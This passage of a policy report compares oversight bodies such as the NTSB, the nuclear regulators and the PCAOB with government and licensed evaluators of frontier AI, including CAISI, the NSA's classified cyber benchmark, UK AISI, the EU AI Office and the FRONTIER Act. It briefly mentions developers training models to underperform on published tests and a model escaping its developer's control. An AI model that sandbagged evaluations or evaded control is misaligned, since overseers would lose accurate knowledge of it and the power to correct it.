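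More than 82% of the board's recommendations have led to safety improvements that the board considers acceptable, according to a letter from Senator Warner's office (2025). The board itself decides what is acceptable, and may accept a different remedy from the one it proposed. The rate also depends on whether open recommendations are counted. If recipients carry out 70 of 100 recommendations acceptably and refuse 15, while 15 remain open, the success rate is 82% of closed recommendations but 70% of all recommendations. The rate counts a minor change to a manual the same as a costly new safety system, and it does not show how long the improvements took.

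Some of the board's recommendations went unadopted for decades. From about 1970 it urged railways to install systems that stop a train automatically before a collision. Congress required these systems only in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. The board has also urged the FAA since 2008 to require cockpit equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. The FAA had not done so by January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a passenger jet without that equipment collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

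A regulator can be right to refuse a recommendation. The NTSB recommends that children under two have their own restraints on aircraft instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The FAA has declined to require this because families would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous. The railway regulator estimated that automatic braking would cost far more than the accidents it prevented. The NTSB's job is to find out what would have prevented an accident, and somebody else has to weigh the side effects and the cost. That is a good reason to keep its findings advisory, provided the regulator explains its refusals.

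### Keeping findings out of damages suits

Congress also limited the legal use of the board's findings. Under the statute as published by GovInfo, no part of the accident report in which the board determines probable cause may serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The regulations in the eCFR define the investigators' factual report separately, and lawyers can generally use the factual report.

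The boundary between admissible facts from an NTSB investigation and the board's inadmissible report can be hard to draw. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which one side argued that facts from the investigation were admissible, but a federal court in Washington State struck out the board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

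The ban helps the board get evidence. Its investigators rely on airlines, manufacturers and unions, which supply engineers and records and take part in the fact-finding as official parties. The airlines and manufacturers would have more reason to withhold evidence if the board's conclusion could determine how much they owed the victims. But the ban also means that injured passengers and bereaved families have to prove the cause again with their own experts. The companies still have an interest in steering the investigation, because its facts can be used in court and its conclusions affect their reputations.

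### Removals at an advisory board

The President nominates the NTSB's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. By law, the President may remove them only for cause. On 5 May 2025, a White House official emailed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, ending his appointment immediately. The email gave no grounds, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The board was then working on nearly 1,250 cases, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

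Brown, a Democrat, sued in June. His lawyers argued in Democracy Forward's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed that December, that his removal was racially discriminatory and violated the board's legal protection against political interference. While the case continued, the Senate confirmed John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, to replace him. Brown filed a second suit to have DeLeeuw removed and get his seat back, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*.

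In March 2026 the administration also dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member. Fortune (2026) reported that Inman denied the White House's allegations against him and called his removal a "political hit job". The board's website then listed only three members, the minimum it needs to make decisions, although DeLeeuw was about to join. In August the NTSB (2026) announced that its new vice-chairman, Michael Graham, was retiring.

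On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed both of Brown's suits. She held that NTSB members exercise executive power and that Congress cannot protect them from removal. She based this on *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. She also rejected the discrimination claim but allowed Brown to refile it. His term was due to end on 31 December 2026, so an appeal was unlikely to put him back in office.

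The decision matters for any American evaluator that hopes to keep its protections by leaving others to act on its findings. The Supreme Court had left that possibility open in *Slaughter*, citing an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which might only assist Congress. The NTSB looked like a good candidate for this exception, but its members lost. However, the board does have some binding powers, since it can compel witnesses to give evidence and hears appeals from pilots and mechanics whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. An evaluator without such powers might do better in court, and a higher court might disagree with Friedrich.

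These removals, like the replacement of the Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers, show that governments also dismiss evaluators whose findings do not bind. But they are weak evidence of interference with findings, because nothing on record connects either dismissal to a particular investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removal, so the NTSB may have been just one target of a campaign to control all such agencies.

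### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from it. The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's panel of reactor experts doubted that enough was known to be sure a planned fast reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC allowed construction to begin and tried to keep the panel's report private. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the panel in law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications.

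The AEC tried to separate regulation from development internally. In 1961 it put the regulatory staff under their own director, who reported straight to the commissioners instead of to the manager in charge of development. But the commissioners remained responsible for both. In the mid-1960s their experts updated an estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident could cause, and the new estimate was higher. The commission did not publish the work until 1973, when critics were threatening to sue for it.

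In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion. Unlike the NTSB, the NRC acts on its own findings, because it both assesses a reactor and grants or refuses the licence.

Four years after the AEC was split, separation had changed the NRC's legal duties more than its behaviour. Much of the NRC's staff and many of its habits came from the AEC. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, a presidential commission found signs that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work. The commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator.

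The industry usually complains that the NRC is too slow. The NRC has good reason to ask for another study, because people will blame it for an accident but rarely thank it for cheap electricity from a reactor it approved. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. A deadline may be a fair response to delay, but telling the regulator to weigh the benefits of nuclear power brings back part of the conflict that Congress removed in 1974, even though the NRC remains a separate agency.

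### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), set up in 2001, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between safety work and other posts in the ministry. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work from outside the ministry.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, led by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

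The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could knock out all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but did not order the company to act. The Nuclear Safety Commission, the outside check, failed too. When it considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, it asked the operators to help explain why they did not need to.

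NISA's position inside the ministry is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Nuclear Safety Commission also failed. The parliamentary inquiry found that the regulators had less expertise than the companies and feared that stricter rules would imply existing plants were unsafe, which would help opponents in court. A separate agency could have the same weaknesses. The inquiry warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough.

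In September 2012 the government replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority is attached to the Environment Ministry, which does not promote nuclear power. The Prime Minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and the law generally bars its staff from returning to the parts of government that promote the industry. New safety standards introduced in 2013 applied to existing reactors as well as new ones.

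The authority has been stricter and slower than NISA. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024, although lawsuits, local opposition and the cost of upgrades explain part of the delay. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, about nine years after the company applied, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor. NISA's record gives little reason to think it would have refused.

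METI, the ministry that promotes nuclear power, has regained some influence. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit on reactors' working lives from the safety law to one that METI administers, so that some reactors could run for more than 60 years. The authority accepted the change by four votes to one. It still inspects ageing reactors and can stop any that fail, but METI now decides how long they may operate.

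### The audit regulator and the SEC

Auditors check the accounts that companies publish, and until 2002 the American profession largely policed itself. That year, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects audit firms, writes auditing standards and punishes firms that break them. The board is a private non-profit corporation funded by fees from companies and brokers. But the SEC, the financial markets regulator, appoints its five members and must approve its budget and any changes to its standards, as Ho explains in *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members*.

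At first the SEC could remove a PCAOB member only for a serious failing. A small Nevada audit firm that the board had criticised and a campaign group called the Free Enterprise Fund argued that this violated the Constitution. In 2010 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. It assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. Board members therefore had two layers of protection from the President, who could not hold anyone responsible for the board's work. The Court struck down the limit on the SEC's power to remove members but left the board's powers intact, so the SEC can now dismiss members at will. The ruling in *Slaughter* relied on this decision and repeated its warning that a "diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability."

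The SEC has used its control freely, replacing the entire board in 2017 and removing the chairman in 2021. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) says a reshuffle after a change of administration is nothing new. Not all of these replacements can be attributed to the 2010 ruling, since some members' terms had already expired.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that keeping both organisations was wasteful because the SEC already supervised the board, and that the board's members earned far too much. Opponents, including the board's chair, Erica Williams, replied that the SEC could not easily replace the experience of the board's inspectors. They also worried that the SEC might have to renegotiate access to audit firms abroad, including in China, which had kept American inspectors out for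 years before reaching an agreement with the PCAOB in 2022. The Senate dropped the proposal in June after its parliamentarian advised that it did not belong in a budget bill.

The SEC then got much of what it wanted without a merger. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed Williams out in July 2025, and in January 2026 the SEC named a new chairman and three new members (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects.

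Atkins had also said he expected the SEC to look at members' pay when it reviewed the next budget, Thomson Reuters reported. The board then proposed cuts, and the SEC approved them. The 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4%, according to *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026). The chairman's pay fell from about $673,000 to $323,000, and the other members' pay fell from about $547,000 to $317,000. Atkins called the budget review a "crucial check" on the board's power over audit firms, CFO Brew (2026) reported. The old salaries were hard to defend as public service pay, but they were set that high partly to attract experienced accountants who could earn as much at the firms they inspected.

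Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He thinks this could let the board inspect more audits. It could also steer inspectors away from problems that a firm has missed or hidden, unless they keep choosing some audits at random. It is too early to know whether inspections have become weaker. But the PCAOB's separate legal status gave it little protection against an SEC that controlled its appointments, removals and money.

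### Two kinds of separation

Accident, nuclear and audit oversight bodies differ in whether they also decide what to do about their findings, and in whether they answer to someone who wants the industry to grow. These two differences are easy to confuse.

| Body | Who acts on its findings | Who promotes the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, until 1975 | The AEC | The AEC |
| NRC | The NRC | A separate energy agency |
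| NISA, until 2012 | Its parent ministry, METI | METI |
| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | The authority | METI |
| NTSB, since 1975 | The FAA and other regulators | Until 1996, the FAA had a duty to promote aviation |
| PCAOB | The PCAOB, under SEC supervision | The SEC has a duty to help companies raise capital |

Separating fact-finding from decisions helps most when the decision-maker's own rules may be at fault. The NRC is separate from the agency that promotes nuclear power, but it could hardly judge its own performance after Three Mile Island, so the President appointed outsiders. Japan's parliament did the same after Fukushima. Aviation has permanent outside investigators, so an independent investigation does not require a disaster large enough to pressure a government into appointing them.

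When the investigator is separate from the regulator, the regulator can ignore a correct finding for decades. Separation also slows rule-making, because the regulator usually has to do its own analysis before it turns a recommendation into a rule. An investigator who cannot reward or punish companies depends more on their goodwill for evidence, which is partly why the NTSB works alongside them and keeps its conclusions out of court.

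Separating evaluation from promotion addresses a different problem, which is that an evaluator may play down bad news to protect an industry it is supposed to build. The AEC and NISA had reason to do this even when none of their own rules was at fault. The same concern motivates proposals to move CAISI, the office that tests AI models, out of the US Commerce Department. An evaluator separated only from promotion can still act on its findings at once, as Japan's authority did at Tsuruga. But it tends to approve things more slowly, and it may lose the technical staff and everyday contact with industry that a promoting ministry has. These problems are easier to fix, by funding specialists and setting deadlines for decisions, than a regulator's reluctance to report a danger.

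## Government evaluators of frontier AI

Most government offices that test frontier AI belong to departments that also want the AI industry to grow. In the United States and Britain, nobody has to follow their findings. In the European Union, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, and since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine the developer or have the model withdrawn from the market.

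### CAISI and its directors

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The office tests whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons.

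Companies let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and no law requires them to continue. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These agreements gave CAISI early access to models from all five leading American developers. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

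In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became CAISI's director. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The White House removed him after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. It is fair to ask about a recent employee's ties, but Burns no longer had a financial stake in Anthropic and could have recused himself from decisions about it.

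His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

The office also lost much of its freedom to publish. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Canada's wildlife committee is better protected because its assessments must go into a public registry.

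Like the Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers, CAISI suffered this interference even though it had no power to bind companies. Officials may have cared about its findings because they were starting to make binding decisions about AI models, but CAISI seems to have had little influence on the main decisions they made in 2026.

### The decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

The government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department formally decided to block Anthropic's models, but Transformer describes the real process as a contest among people close to the President, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall later held technical meetings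 with Anthropic. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Part of this account rests on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot see what CAISI advised in private. If the account is right, CAISI's place in the department that made the decision gave it neither influence over the decision nor protection from the White House. The department had a power that could take a model off the market, but no rule required it to consult its own evaluator before using that power.

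Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISI officials were reporting informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the change could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, since CAISI has lacked influence and the decision to remove Burns came from the White House.

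### Bills to write CAISI into law

CAISI has no permanent basis in law. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill that would give it one and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That vote was the bill's latest reported step.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would protect the office more than its director. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Testing would stay voluntary. The director could publish an assessment but would not have to, and would need a company's consent to reveal information the company had supplied. The law would expire after five years.

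Two other clauses matter more for binding force. One gives the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would have helped CAISI during the dispute over Anthropic's models. The other bars federal, state and local governments from using information a company has shared with CAISI to regulate that company's related activities. Companies would have less reason to withhold evidence, just as airlines have less reason to withhold it when the law keeps a crash report out of damages suits. But if CAISI learned from a company's data that a model was dangerous, a regulator could not act on that data.

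Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

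Obernolte and Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. One section would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations that audit AI developers. They had not introduced the bill by July, and most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

Some legislators have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's job is to promote economic growth. H.R. 9363 only allows the Secretary to study moving it elsewhere within Commerce or creating a separate agency there. None of the other departments would be neutral either. The Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) buys and uses AI systems.

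### The National Security Agency's classified test

On 2 June 2026 Trump gave the main role in judging models' hacking abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. His Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

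1. The NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark, meaning a standard test of how capable a model is at cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director determines whether a model qualifies. A developer may ask for an answer while the model is still in development.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

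The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release. The label creates no legal duty, and a developer can refuse to provide early access. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers still cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency has to run its benchmark whether they cooperate or not. This is true only of the benchmark, which the NSA can run on any model it can obtain. Refusing early access might still be risky, because the government has used export controls to block a company's models.

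The government defends the order by arguing that advanced AI strengthens the country but also creates security problems that agencies have to handle together. With early access to a model that finds weaknesses in software, the government and operators of critical infrastructure could repair their systems before criminals or foreign governments obtained similar tools. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which cannot easily afford their own experts.

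The order does not explain why the benchmark must be classified. One plausible reason is that publishing the tasks would show attackers which methods the government worries about. Another is that developers could train a model to do badly on published tasks. The NSA's hacking experience makes it a natural choice to write the test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The order is less clear, because three agencies develop the benchmark together and the clause that gives the director the final "determination" could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both. The director must also consult other officials, including the President's science adviser, but they all work for the President and none is from the Commerce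 Department. NIST helps design the system, but neither it nor CAISI has a formal role in judging a model.

The Federation proposes bringing in research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on fees from AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessors could catch technical errors, and the extra step would probably take little time. But the centres it names work closely with the agencies that run the benchmark, and the Defense Department already pays them under contract, so they would be much less independent of the NSA than they would be of the developers.

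It is hard to tell how the system works in practice. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said the agencies had finished the testing framework by its August deadline. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret, because publishing the procedure would give an attacker little help.

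### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and how the federal government should respond to them. The report is due at the start of February 2027 if that period began with the announcement on 4 October. The group had published no recommendations by early November.

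The group's instructions suggest that it will not ask for binding evaluations. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the group will treat the industry as mainly responsible for managing risk. It will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing legal powers. Its functions could later pass to a government agency, so it may affect CAISI's future even if it proposes no new law.

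Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this approach neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The NSA's benchmark fits his description. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gives patients dangerous medical advice could still pass it.

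### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has little more formal protection than CAISI. It is part of a government ministry, no statute guarantees its budget or its right to publish, and companies give it access voluntarily. Ministers can also change its work. When they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on security risks, not bias or freedom of speech.

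AISI nonetheless seems to have more influence. It works with other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and supplies evidence to regulators. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is imperfect evidence that AISI does better work, because companies decide what to include and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

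Money is a more likely explanation for the difference than advisory status or access alone, since both offices are advisory and both have agreements with the main developers. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, though CAISI's small staff is respected and includes Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models. AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding by Transformer's count, and about eight times by the Associated Press's. The counts differ mainly because Transformer includes half of a $10 million loan in CAISI's annual budget. On either count, AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year.

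Political support probably matters too. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. These ties help the institute get the government's attention but also make it more dependent on the government of the day. Britain has also had less reason to suppress AISI's findings. The developers AISI tests are mostly foreign, apart from London-based Google DeepMind, and the British government has had no public dispute with any of them like the American government's dispute with Anthropic.

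Companies may still show AISI unfinished models because its role is advisory and it cannot stop their release. A comparison with CAISI cannot test this, because neither office has binding powers. Evaluators need some way to see models before release. New York State's new testing programme, run by a centre at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists, can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It therefore cannot warn anyone about models it has not seen, although federal officials cannot easily silence it.

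AISI's access also affects what it publishes. Its first test results, released in May 2024, identified the five models only by colour. It has since published results for named models, including joint reports with its American counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Those reports depended on the companies' cooperation, and if an institute embarrassed a developer too often, the developer might provide its next model late or not at all.

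In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a planned bill would make companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The government had introduced no such bill by September 2026.

### The EU's AI Office and scientific panel

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk", broadly meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable.

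Developers of models with systemic risk have to test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission publishes a list of these models, so a company can predict whether the rules will apply to it, which it cannot do with the NSA's secret threshold. But training computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and a better training method can produce the same abilities with less computation. The NSA's test, if it is a good one, measures the dangerous ability directly.

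The Commission usually begins by asking a developer for documents. If these do not settle whether the developer has followed the rules, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. In either case, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

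After an evaluation, the European Commission can require a developer to comply with the EU AI Act. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can also require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses access or ignores a required measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can cancel or change the fine.

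These obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to know whether the Commission will use its powers firmly or whether companies will become less open with its staff.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Its members must be independent of AI developers, may not take instructions from anyone and must publish their interests. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should be classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission may then request information, evaluate the model or give it that classification, but it does not have to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, but the Commission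 can decline.

The panel adds outside expertise to the Commission, which itself writes guidance, investigates, evaluates and punishes. But the Commission chooses the panel's members. It also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has repeatedly objected to EU rules on technology companies. Britain raised its cost-effectiveness threshold for new medicines as part of a trade deal, and the Commission could face similar pressure not to act against an American model.

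| Body | Legal force | Who appoints its head or members | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Advisory | Commerce Department; the White House has removed a director | Voluntary agreements | Halted in June 2026 |
| NSA, under Order 14409 | Label with no legal duties attached | President, with the Senate's consent | Voluntary, up to 30 days early | Benchmark classified |
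| UK AISI | Advisory | Government ministry | Voluntary agreements | Publishes findings, partly by agreement with companies |
| EU AI Office | Commission can fine developers and restrict models | European Commission | Can demand it | Public list of systemic-risk models; trade secrets protected |
| EU scientific panel | Can alert the AI Office, which need not act | European Commission | Through the Commission | Members' interests are public |

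### What binding findings would change

If CAISI's findings bound companies, its director would probably become an officer of the United States, as the members of the Preventive Services Task Force did. H.R. 9363 already has the Secretary of Commerce appoint the director, which would suit an officer whom the Secretary supervises. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the director from dismissal. Congress would have to drop the ban on using companies' information to regulate them. It would also have to require companies to give CAISI access to their models, because few would volunteer a model for a test that could keep it off the market. A budget of $10 million or $20 million would be small for an office that wealthy companies could take to court over every adverse finding.

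If CAISI's findings were legally binding, it might have a reason to publish them that it now lacks, unless the government classified the evidence. An agency that restricts a company normally has to give reasons that a court can review, whereas nobody can easily force an adviser to explain a report it never released. For example, a judge suspended changes to American vaccine policy partly because officials had not explained them.

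The secrecy of the NSA's test would become a much greater problem if its label determined whether a company could release a model, because the company would have to challenge a score on a test it had not seen, against a threshold it did not know. Judges can examine secret evidence privately, but they tend to defer to the government on national security. Congress could let a separate body with security clearances check the test and hear appeals. It could do less to stop a president from removing the NSA's director. Trump dismissed Timothy Haugh from that post in April 2025 without giving a public reason.

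Britain could make AISI's findings binding through a separate law that refers to them, as it did with the vaccine committee. That would be quick, but the institute would still have only the safeguards of an adviser. Ministers would still control its money, leadership and choice of subjects, and companies could still withhold their models. A statute creating the arm's-length body Kyle described could address all of these weaknesses. It would also need to set a published standard and allow appeals, since AISI now designs its own tests and can change them as models improve. Some developers might respond by releasing new models later in Britain than elsewhere.

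The EU has already taken this step for the AI Office, but not for its scientific panel. If the panel's alerts automatically restricted a model, part-time experts would have a great deal of power to act on a suspicion. A more modest rule could require the AI Office to open an evaluation within a fixed period or publish its reasons for refusing, much as British ministers must explain why they reject a recommended minimum wage. Developers would gain little from lobbying the panel, because an alert could only start an inquiry. The Commission would have more reason to choose members who are reluctant to issue alerts, so another institution, such as the European Parliament, would need a say in appointing them.

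## Licensed and embedded private evaluators of frontier AI

Private organisations also evaluate AI developers. A bill in Congress would license these evaluators and require the largest American developers to hire one. Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few work inside their companies as embedded evaluators. Neither arrangement would let an evaluator stop a model's release on its own.

### Who would have to hire a licensed evaluator

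Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill, H.R. 9925, grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. As of September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction.

The bill covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Their duties grow with their size:

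- Every such developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Each year an outside auditor checks whether it has done so.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO).

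The yearly auditor checks whether a developer keeps its own promises, while the IVO judges whether those promises and the developer's practices are good enough.

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that under these thresholds, a company that had not yet earned any revenue could spend far more than $10 billion on a dangerous model without needing an IVO. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better training methods produced the same abilities with less computation.

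To decide what is good enough, the IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable chance that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to in certain ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

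Accident investigators leave this kind of weighing to the regulator. An expert on biological weapons can estimate how much a model would help a terrorist, but has no special authority on the value of faster medical research. Two competent IVOs could find the same level of danger and reach opposite verdicts, which gives a developer a reason to look for the one that values benefits more highly.

### Licences and conflicts of interest

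A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill sets no term or grounds for removal, so the Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary at will under the rule the Supreme Court applied to the Preventive Services Task Force. The bill also authorises no money for the licensing work.

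An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its methods and staff. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to regulations due within 180 days. Those regulations must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. The bill itself bars the yearly auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

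King notes that the developer would choose its own IVO. The bill does not say who pays, but a company that hires an evaluator normally does. Gujarat's pollution auditors and the credit rating agencies worked on the same terms. King expects competition to improve the work because no developer wants a slow or incompetent evaluator. But a developer may also want a lenient one, in which case leniency would also help an evaluator win business.

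The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a good reason to report problems in writing, but revocation depends on somebody discovering the inadequate safeguards. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO could approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong.

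Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. But unlike the random re-checks in Gujarat, these assessments would happen only when an official asked for them.

Losing the licence would also be almost the only penalty for careless work. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take the job, since a small nonprofit could not pay for a disaster that killed thousands. But this protection goes further than necessary, because Congress could have capped damages instead.

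### What an adverse assessment would cause

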